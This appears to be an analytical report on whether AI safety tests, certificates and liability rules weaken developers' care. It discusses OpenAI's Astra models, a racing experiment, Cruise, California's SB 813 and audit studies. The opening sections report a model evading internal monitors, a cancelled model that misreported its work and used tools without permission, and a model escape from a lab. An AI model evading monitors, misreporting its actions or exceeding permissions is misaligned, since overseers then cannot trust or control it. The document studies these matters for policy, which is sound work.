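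OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged a less favorable result. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to. The company released Astra anyway and added monitoring whenever customers used it with tools. Critics could see this as overconfidence after good results elsewhere. OpenAI could answer that it had weighed a known weakness against several improvements, as release decisions require. A quick release shows a loss of care only if the company skipped a check it would otherwise have made.

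#### The cancelled model

GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor was about what it had done, and it was more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the model's release over safety concerns. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare step for a major developer.

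OpenAI cancelled the successor to GPT-6 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted. Less than four weeks earlier, it had published favourable alignment results for Astra. The cancellation is evidence against the simplest form of moral licensing, in which one good result leads a company to approve the next release with little scrutiny.

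OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its work, and after a summer of incidents, any further misbehaviour would have been more embarrassing. OpenAI also expected to have more capable models later, so it lost less by cancelling this one than it would have by cancelling its only new product.

#### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also respond to a worrying test result by withholding a model from release while its own staff keep using it, which leaves some of the danger in place. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

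Holding back a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it gives much less protection against a model escaping from a laboratory, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A company that withholds a model from sale and uses it more heavily to write its own code has become more careful about misuse and perhaps less careful about escape.

All of these are responses to bad results, so we can learn little from them about how developers respond to good ones. A developer could tighten its safeguards after every alarming result and still relax them too much when a test goes well. Models that passed comfortably would be the most informative cases, but developers have little reason to publish details of the precautions they then skipped.

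### An experiment on racing

Competition is the main rival explanation for reduced care. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment in which people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company competing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

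Unsafe development also paid more immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever was ahead then won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything:

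chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. The rate was 64% in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe.

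The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only narrowly (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 in the other). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds fell slightly with each step behind. The researchers ran these analyses after their planned predictions had failed, so the result needs a new test.

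No player in the experiment passed a safety test or saw a certificate, so the experiment cannot show whether passing makes a developer less careful. It does suggest that people can take considerable risks in a race without a credential to reassure them.

The results also allow a rough estimate of risk compensation. If the low-risk group had chosen Unsafe only as often as the 60% group, its average chance of a setback after winning would have been about 5.6%, compared with 33.5% for the 60% group. It chose Unsafe more often, which raised the figure to about 6.4% and offset only about 3% of the reduction in risk. This comparison is weak because the researchers recruited the low-risk group months later and it contained a much larger share of South Africans. After they adjusted for such factors, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant.

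With a small change, the experiment could test whether safety credentials lead players to take more risk. The researchers could keep the maximum risk at 60% for everyone and truthfully tell a random half of the players that their company had passed a safety inspection at the start. If those players chose Unsafe more often despite seeing the same risk figure, the credential would be the cause. Showing the inspection result to both players in some pairs and to only one in others would reveal whether players take more risk because they feel safe or because they expect their rival to speed up.

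### Cruise's expanded permit

Driverless cars offer a case in which regulators gave a company permission to do more on a known date. Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Before then, Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city.

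A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues separate permits for driverless vehicles, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States two days later.

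Nothing so far shows that the permit made Cruise careless, though the order of events fits that idea. City officials had complained for months before the vote about robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles. General Motors was counting on Cruise for $1 billion in revenue in 2025, so Cruise had a strong reason to expand quickly whatever the commission decided. Waymo received the same permission on the same day and had no comparable crash that autumn, although it may have been more careful to begin with.

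The technical cause does not suggest that the permit was responsible either. Engineers investigating for Cruise found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and then made the car pull over. To connect this fault to the permit, an investigator would have to show that Cruise dropped or shortened a test of that manoeuvre after 10 August, and that the test would probably have revealed the fault. If the flawed software was already in use in July, the permit could have increased the number of journeys on which it might fail, without making anyone less careful.

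Cruise's failure to tell regulators clearly about the dragging was itself a serious lapse. A law firm that the company hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Moral licensing might predict that a company with official approval would feel free to be less frank, but a company that feared losing its permit would have been tempted to do the same.

Better evidence could come from Cruise's internal records. An investigator could compare how many remote staff supervised each car, how long engineers tested each software update, and how quickly they dealt with near misses, before and after the vote. Cruise also operated in Phoenix and Austin, where the California decision did not apply. If Cruise assigned fewer remote staff to each car in San Francisco but not in those cities, the permit would be a plausible cause. Software testing would be harder to compare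 this way, because reduced testing could affect cars in every city.

### Do safety tests mainly help companies look safe?

Safety-washing means making a product or company look safer than it is. Critics argue that developers can choose convenient tests, publicise good scores and reassure people who might otherwise demand stronger precautions. The company then has less reason to take those precautions, even if nobody inside it believes the publicity.

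Scores on some safety benchmarks tend to rise as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 26 chat models' results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score per model, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each of several common safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match people's preferences. This was higher than the average correlation among the ability tests themselves, which was 0.68.

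A developer could improve its MT-Bench score by training a larger model, without any safety work, and present the improvement as progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with many other safety benchmarks. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new one report how closely its scores correlate with general ability.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, so part of the improvement may be real. But the same systems can do more harm when misused, and a score that combines accidents and misuse is a poor measure of overall risk. This is false assurance from an unsound or misread credential, and it can occur even if the developer stays as careful as before.

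Some people also distrust the term "safety-washing". Nobody yet knows the best way to make advanced AI safe, so it is easy to make this accusation against anyone who favours a different approach. For example, a researcher who works on discrimination by AI systems may sincerely regard that as safety work, while someone worried about human extinction may see it as a distraction.

#### Tests that bring bad news

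Supporters of testing reply that a demanding test forces a developer to confront risks it would rather ignore. Experts asked OpenAI's model Astra to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, which helped persuade OpenAI that the model had reached the Critical level. Without those tests, the company might have released Astra with the safeguards it used for High models.

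The benefit of outside testing depends on what happens after a test goes badly. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, says that outside testers can find problems but cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. Bogen wants agreed ways to measure safety, channels for telling affected outsiders about failures, a duty to fix them, and clarity about who is responsible for that. Without these, Bogen warns, testing could become a "checkbox exercise".

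The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since one company can run some tests for publicity and others to find danger. A company that only wanted to look safe would release its models on schedule whatever the tests found, and would stop running tests that gave awkward results. OpenAI's delays and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra are hard to reconcile with that behavior. They do not rule out selective testing, because outsiders learn mainly about the tests a company decides to report.

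### The records that researchers would need

Developers publish a lot about their models' behavior and much less about that of their staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including deception, resistance to misuse, health advice and evasion of monitoring, and includes outside evaluations. Researchers could use it to judge the model, but to judge whether passing a test made the company less careful, they would also need to know what the company had planned to do before it saw the result.

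The most useful records would be:

- the planned release date and the precautions planned for each model, written down before testing;
- every evaluation the company ran, including failed and repeated ones, with the time and staff that each received;
- every later change to safeguards, monitoring or testing, with its date and the reason given at the time;
- exceptions to the company's rules, and who approved them;
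- internal uses of each model, including those that continued after the company delayed its release.

With these records, researchers could compare what happened after narrow passes and narrow failures. They would have to set aside changes that the framework explicitly allows, such as leaving out a safeguard that only High models need, and look at precautions that should not depend on the result. For example, passing a cybersecurity test is no good reason for a company to shorten its tests for deception. If a company repeatedly shortens them after passing, and its rivals' releases don't explain the timing, passing has probably made it less careful.

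To detect a fall in testing time of half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 63 decisions made after passes and 63 made after other results, if the decisions were independent. They would need more in practice, because decisions within one company are related. No company releases that many major models in a year, but developers also test intermediate versions during training, and each of those tests leads to a decision about whether to continue.

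Companies may refuse to publish such records because they reveal commercial plans and security weaknesses, but independent reviewers could examine them in confidence. Anthropic's policy already provides for external review of its risk reports, and a reviewer could ask to see each test result along with the release plan from before the test.

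## Does a certificate that limits legal liability weaken the reason to be careful?

A certificate that limits a firm's liability, its duty to pay for harm it causes, can weaken the firm's reason to take precautions that the certificate doesn't require. This effect is smaller if the firm was unlikely to pay for the harm anyway. In that case, the certificate can improve safety by requiring precautions that the firm would have skipped. In 2025 California considered giving certified AI systems near-total immunity from lawsuits, but the law it passed in September 2026 only lets courts treat an audit as evidence.

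### What liability does to a firm's sums

In the standard economic model of accidents, a firm chooses the level of care that minimises:

cost of care + (share of harm it must pay × chance of harm × size of harm)

Suppose an AI system has a 3% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and $1 million of extra testing would cut the chance to 1%. A developer that must pay for all the harm would run the tests, because they reduce its expected liability by $2 million. If a certificate cut its share to 25%, the developer would skip the tests, because they would reduce its expected liability by only $500,000, which is less than they cost.

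| Share of harm the developer pays | Expected cost if it tests | Expected cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million + $1 million = $2 million | $3 million |
| 25% | $1 million + $0.25 million = $1.25 million | $0.75 million |

The tests prevent $2 million of expected harm, so the developer gains from running them only if it would have to pay for more than half of any harm. If it would pay for only 25%, there is moral hazard, because on average the developer comes out $500,000 ahead by skipping the tests while other people suffer $2 million more harm.

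The model counts compensation as a company's only loss from an accident. If the certified developer would also lose more than $25 million in business from customers who left, it would still test, because its total loss would again exceed half of the harm. Such a loss is more plausible for a well-known consumer brand than for a small supplier unknown to the public.

### Precautions that the certificate leaves out

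If the certificate requires the $1 million of testing, the developer can't skip the tests and keep its protection. But it might still skip precautions that the certificate doesn't mention. Suppose monitoring for new kinds of misuse after release costs $300,000 and cuts the chance of harm by another half a percentage point, which prevents $500,000 of expected harm. A fully liable developer would pay for the monitoring, but one that bears 25% of the harm would not, because monitoring would reduce its expected liability by only $125,000.

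Many developers are not fully liable in practice. Victims may never learn that an AI system caused their loss, or may be unable to prove it. A start-up with $45 million can pay for at most 45% of a $100 million harm, so it has too little at stake to pay for either the tests or the monitoring. A certificate that requires the tests would make this start-up safer.

| Developer | Precautions it takes | Chance of harm | Its expected cost |
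|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable, no certificate | Testing and monitoring | 0.5% | $1.8 million |
| Able to pay only 45%, no certificate | None | 3% | $1.35 million |
| Either one, certified and paying 25% | Testing | 1% | $1.25 million |

The same certificate doubles the risk at the fully liable developer and cuts it by two thirds at the start-up. Unfortunately, the developer would also pay more for the audit, up to $550,000 compared with the start-up's $100,000. An audit costing $300,000 would therefore attract only the developer, which would then drop its monitoring.

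A law could avoid this by making the assessment compulsory and leaving liability unchanged. The start-up would have to test, and the fully liable developer would still have a reason to monitor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) takes a similar view of a proposed federal framework in which the government must evaluate models before release but can't block them. It regards liability for severe harms as the backstop, with "no blanket safe harbor", meaning no general rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a stated standard.

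### Four legal effects a certificate can have

| Legal effect | What an injured person can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Sue only over intentional misconduct | California's SB 813, March 2025 version |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Win by producing evidence of carelessness | SB 813, May 2025 version |
| Evidence | Sue as before, while the court takes the audit into account | SB 813 as signed in 2026 |
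| Presumption of conformity | Sue as before, since the presumption concerns regulators | The EU's AI Act |

#### Immunity

The original SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence against claims that a system had injured someone or damaged property, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), explains that this protection extended to businesses and individuals who used the system, even if they were negligent. For example, a company could have noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, put the cars on the road anyway and owed nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars.

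The exception for intentional misconduct could have further weakened the reason to be careful. The committee pointed out that a business that examined a certified system and found a danger might later appear to have caused the harm on purpose, so it was legally safer not to examine the system. The economic model predicts that an immune firm will spend too little on precautions, but this exception would have given the firm a reason to avoid even free information about dangers.

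Withdrawing the certificate after an accident would not have helped the victims, because the defence depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury. A coalition of consumer and child-advocacy groups objected that a developer would have kept its immunity even if the certifier had already begun decertification.

#### A presumption that victims can rebut

After these objections, the bill's author replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. The protection no longer covered businesses that merely used the system. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an injured person could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

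Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A developer that runs the $1 million of tests in the example would owe nothing for the remaining risk, so testing costs it $1 million and skipping the tests costs it $3 million. Even if the presumption defeats some claims against a careless developer, testing is still cheaper as long as victims can rebut the presumption more than a third of the time.

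How often people who sue would succeed depends on who has the evidence. They normally have to prove carelessness in a negligence case anyway, so the presumption might change little if a developer had ignored public warnings. It would protect the developer more if the only proof of a skipped test was in the developer's own files.

#### Evidence for either side

As signed, SB 813 makes the fact that a company underwent an audit to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer can point to the audit as a sign of care, but the court can still decide that a careful developer would have done more. Developers therefore still have most of their reason to take precautions beyond the standard.

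An audit can also help the victim, because the report may be the best evidence against a developer that ignored the auditor's warning of a fault. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, says that such information can help people bring cases and help companies show that their processes were defensible. The risk of creating evidence against itself could tempt a developer to commission an audit too narrow to find anything embarrassing.

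The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such claims, had argued that courts could already consider whether a company met good independent standards. If they were right, this part of the law mostly confirms existing practice.

#### The European presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that AI providers meet the Act's requirements if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. This presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. It lowers the risk of a fine or a ban on sales, but it doesn't decide whether someone injured by the system can claim compensation.

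The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for harm from products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules, but following those rules doesn't prove that it isn't defective. A European developer therefore keeps most of its financial reason to do more than the rules require.

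#### Approval that blocks lawsuits indirectly

A certificate can also limit liability when federal approval overrides state law, a doctrine called preemption. *Certified Uncertain*, by Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, a legal advocacy group, illustrates this with American cases on drugs and medical devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court let a patient sue over an inadequate warning on a brand-name drug because the maker could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval. Makers of generic drugs escaped similar claims in *PLIVA v. Mensing* because federal law required them to copy the brand-name label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, federal approval of a medical device barred claims about its approved design and labelling.

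The economic model helps distinguish these cases. Liability can't make a generic manufacturer improve a warning it isn't able to change, though it might make the firm stop selling the drug. A device maker can keep looking for faults after approval and ask to change the design, so protecting it from lawsuits removes a useful incentive. An AI developer is in a similar position because it can usually update its model at any time.

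### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

California's legislature weakened the legal effect of certification in SB 813 over about 16 months. By January 2026, the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption of care. That July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed the clause on evidence among the amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

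The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", private auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make them liable. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. On 18 November the governor recommended further measures, including independent testing and emergency powers. The Quantum Space's *AI Safety Needs Independent Oversight. But Who Sets the Rules?* (2026) describes these as proposals rather than legal requirements.

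Other states have tried different designs. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors every year to check whether they comply with it. A long summary of the bill's audit rules by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no protection from lawsuits in return. Ohio has considered a bill on independent verification organisations, and Connecticut has considered a pilot programme.

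#### Federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would require large developers to undergo twice-yearly audits by licensed verification organisations. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill.

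*A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the draft includes a liability shield for verifiers. The shield protects verifiers rather than developers, but it can weaken the reason to be careful in the same way. A verifier that nobody can sue saves money by looking less closely, unless it fears losing its licence. Without any shield, though, verifiers might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, because one missed fault could bankrupt them.

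The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If courts read this ban broadly, it could limit some lawsuits under state law, whether or not a developer had passed an audit.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act comes closest to a conventional safe harbour. Developers would gain protection from lawsuits by disclosing their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The disclosures could help professionals such as doctors judge a system's limits, but developers would not have to pass a test, so one could disclose a mediocre evaluation and still qualify.

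Other bills would strengthen liability. In October 2026 Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A draft by Sen. Marsha Blackburn has sections on a compulsory evaluation programme for advanced AI and on liability for developers and deployers.

#### The White House accord and industry plans

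The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that it leaves room for later legislation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms partly as "police yourselves".

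Passing an audit under the accord doesn't change a company's liability, because a voluntary promise can't remove the rights of people who never agreed to it. But a court might treat the accord as evidence of what careful developers do, and a signatory that skipped its audits would then be easier to sue.

AI companies have also proposed systems of outside assessment, and Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares two of them. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors consider unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that some proposals call for a single independent or semi-independent testing body. TechNet, a technology trade group, would rather build on existing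 standards bodies such as ISO. A private standards body cannot grant immunity, so its standards would affect liability only if judges treated them as a measure of reasonable care or legislators wrote them into law.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Effect on developers' liability |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law, with auditor criteria due by 2028 | Courts can consider an audit but need not follow it |
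| Great American AI Act | Draft | Shields verifiers, with no reported shield for developers who pass |
| RISE Act | Not enacted | Protects developers who disclose, whether or not they pass a test |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Makes developers easier to sue |
| White House accord | In effect but voluntary | None directly |
| Industry standards body | Proposal | None unless courts or legislators adopt its standards |

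### Would certification raise the minimum?

Supporters of certification argue that liability is a poor guide for developers because nobody knows how courts will apply it to AI. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check for themselves. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) welcomes such rulings because they push companies to be accurate. But a company that must wait for a court ruling to learn how careful it has to be may spend too little on safety or withhold a useful product. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that developers would seek verification to gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

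A developer can learn from a published standard what courts are likely to expect, even if meeting it doesn't guarantee immunity. Some supporters of liability protection would also limit it to harm caused by users' misuse, which a developer can only partly prevent. Developers would still be liable for their own mistakes, though these can be hard to separate from misuse. If a criminal gets past weak safeguards, for instance, the harm results from both.

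A voluntary scheme also has to give developers a reason to join. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, was asking state legislators to offer some legal immunity to companies that prove they follow safety standards. After California removed the legal protection from SB 813, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The California Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. California's law will test whether it is, since developers can now seek an audit but are not guaranteed any legal protection for doing so.

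Critics expect the tests to be weak. Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to lower their standards, and the committee warned that immunity would lead developers to do no more than certification requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If a law like that also protected employers from discrimination claims, job applicants would lose a legal remedy for almost no benefit.

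Depp worries instead that jurors might mistake a certificate for a government guarantee. That mistake could protect a careless developer even under a law that treats the certificate only as evidence. But Depp also opposes special strict liability for AI, which would make developers pay without proof of negligence, including for risks they didn't create or control.

The best available evidence that liability affects safety comes from medical devices. Depp reports that Galasso and Luo (2026) found that manufacturers introduced fewer new products in years when they faced product-liability lawsuits, and that the lawsuits led firms to develop safer devices. This supports both the critics' claim that liability encourages precautions and the supporters' claim that it holds back new products. It doesn't show how much less careful firms would be if a certificate removed part of their liability.

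For AI, I find the critics more persuasive about immunity than about certification. Tests of AI systems still miss many dangers, so there are many worthwhile precautions that no certificate would require. Supporters are right that liability is weak for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer, but immunity is then worth little to the developer too, as with the start-up that would pay only $100,000 for it. Compulsory assessment would make such a company more careful than an offer of immunity would.

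Many participants in this debate have money at stake. Fathom sponsored SB 813 while hoping to become a certifier under it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord for not defining who may conduct independent assessments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and would probably gain from a rule that only qualified firms may do the work. Still, readers can easily check this criticism against the text of the accord. Claims that certification makes AI safer are harder to check, so a seller's financial interest matters more when judging them. Lawyers who represent injured people also have a stake, since they would lose business if certificates blocked lawsuits.

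## Which features of a credential keep people careful?

The best-supported way to keep credential holders careful is to stop them choosing and paying their own auditors. In a large randomised experiment, factories polluted less once their auditors no longer depended on them for business. Grades and accuracy scores help people choose between AI systems, but nobody has shown that they keep people checking the system they chose. Warnings have weak and inconsistent effects. We have no direct evidence on whether expiry dates and re-testing after updates keep people careful, though both make sense in theory.

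### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

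Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, they changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors at random, so that plants could not shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
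3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better set of auditors.

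Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants improved the most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment dealt with false credentials, so it cannot show whether people relax after an honest audit. But it shows that credential holders take more precautions when it becomes harder to get a good report while skipping them.

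Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business even when auditors are re-checked. Well-paid auditors can still take bribes on top of their pay if nobody checks their work. Even infrequent re-checks can deter fraud. If each plant has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies reports at ten plants has an 89% chance of facing at least one.

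J-PAL, the research network the experimenters belong to, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015. The new rules also require a second check of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

An audit of an AI model would be easier to re-check than an audit of a factory, because a developer can store the exact version that the auditor tested, whereas a factory's pollution can change between the audit and the re-check. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, and far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Gujarat's regulator can also close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and a truthful audit of an AI model may change little if nobody has the power to act on it.

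### Grades, scores and stated limits

Most certificates are pass or fail, so a buyer can't tell whether an uncertified product failed or never applied. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a label with red, yellow and green grades. One hundred people in Germany and Austria rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some of which had a label. The higher the grade, the more people trusted the product and the more willing they were to use it. They rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones.

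A graded label can make people warier of a weak product, which a simple pass mark cannot do. It would also help buyers tell apart the Canadian firms that barely passed their safety audit and the much safer ones with nearly perfect scores.

However, participants in Pfeuffer's experiment trusted products with a green label more than unlabelled ones, so grades could make users of the best products less careful. The experiment could not test this, because participants did not use the products and had no output to check. They had also just read an explanation of the grades, which most shoppers would not have done.

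#### When a score leaves something out

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) examines scores that are accurate but incomplete. In the experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some people saw each system's score on an accuracy test. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose poor training data made them fail in actual use.

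How much a high score was worth depended on how many of the systems were bad:

| Bad systems | Good systems among those with high scores | Right answers, choosing any system at random | Right answers, choosing at random among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 4 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so if nine systems in ten are bad, people should ignore even the systems with high scores. Similarly, if a third of bad products can pass a certification test, a certificate is good evidence only in a market of mostly good products.

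Seeing the scores gave people about 1.2 more right answers per ten decisions when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Encouragingly, the scores improved people's choice of system without reliably changing how often they handed over decisions. But people could not check a system's answer before accepting it, so the experiment did not measure the most important precaution for many AI products.

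Another group also saw the quality of each system's training data. Nine of their ten systems were bad, but they could tell for certain which one was good. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions to it, and many would have done better by using it more. People can therefore be too cautious even when they have full information.

#### Showing people how a system fails

A certificate could also show its readers how the product fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 2026) gave 418 people in the United Kingdom one of five introductions to an AI system that looks for skin cancer. The most candid introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin could greatly change the system's answer. Participants then judged 15 of the system's predictions, and the researchers compared these judgements with the system's performance.

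The frankest introduction had small and inconsistent effects. On three of six measures, it changed how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, compared with an introduction that gave no examples. It made no reliable difference to their trust in the system as a whole after the researchers adjusted for earlier differences between people.

The set of 15 predictions people saw explained about 6% of the variation in their trust ratings, and the introduction added about 5%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions mattered more than the introduction, based on how well people's trust matched the system's performance. The set explained about 31% of the variation in that match, and the introduction added only about 3%. This comparison is misleading because the system performed better on some sets than on others, so the match would vary between sets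 even if everyone gave the same ratings.

People's judgements did not become more accurate over the 15 predictions, unsurprisingly, since nobody told them which were right. In the bacteria experiment described in *Certified But Imperfect*, by contrast, people's experience of the system soon influenced them more than its certificate did.

### Telling people to be careful

Asking people to be sceptical does not seem to help. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments with 131 people, who sorted shapes into categories or judged whether pictures were real. They first worked alone and later received advice they believed came from an AI system. Some were told to remain sceptical and check every piece of advice, and the rest received neutral instructions.

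Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a score that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the categories apart. The advice raised d′ by 0.85 among people told to be sceptical and by 0.89 among the others. The sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct advice, and wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. The sceptical group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, and the other group accepted 46%. The instruction seems to have made people a little more reluctant to take advice without helping them tell which advice was wrong.

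A warning that stays on screen can lower people's trust in a chatbot without changing what they are willing to do, though it might still work better than an instruction they read once. In the sycophancy trial, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, participants talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and it took their side. The strongest warning, which stayed above the chat throughout, told them that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and that this could harm their relationships. People who saw it trusted the chatbot less but were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

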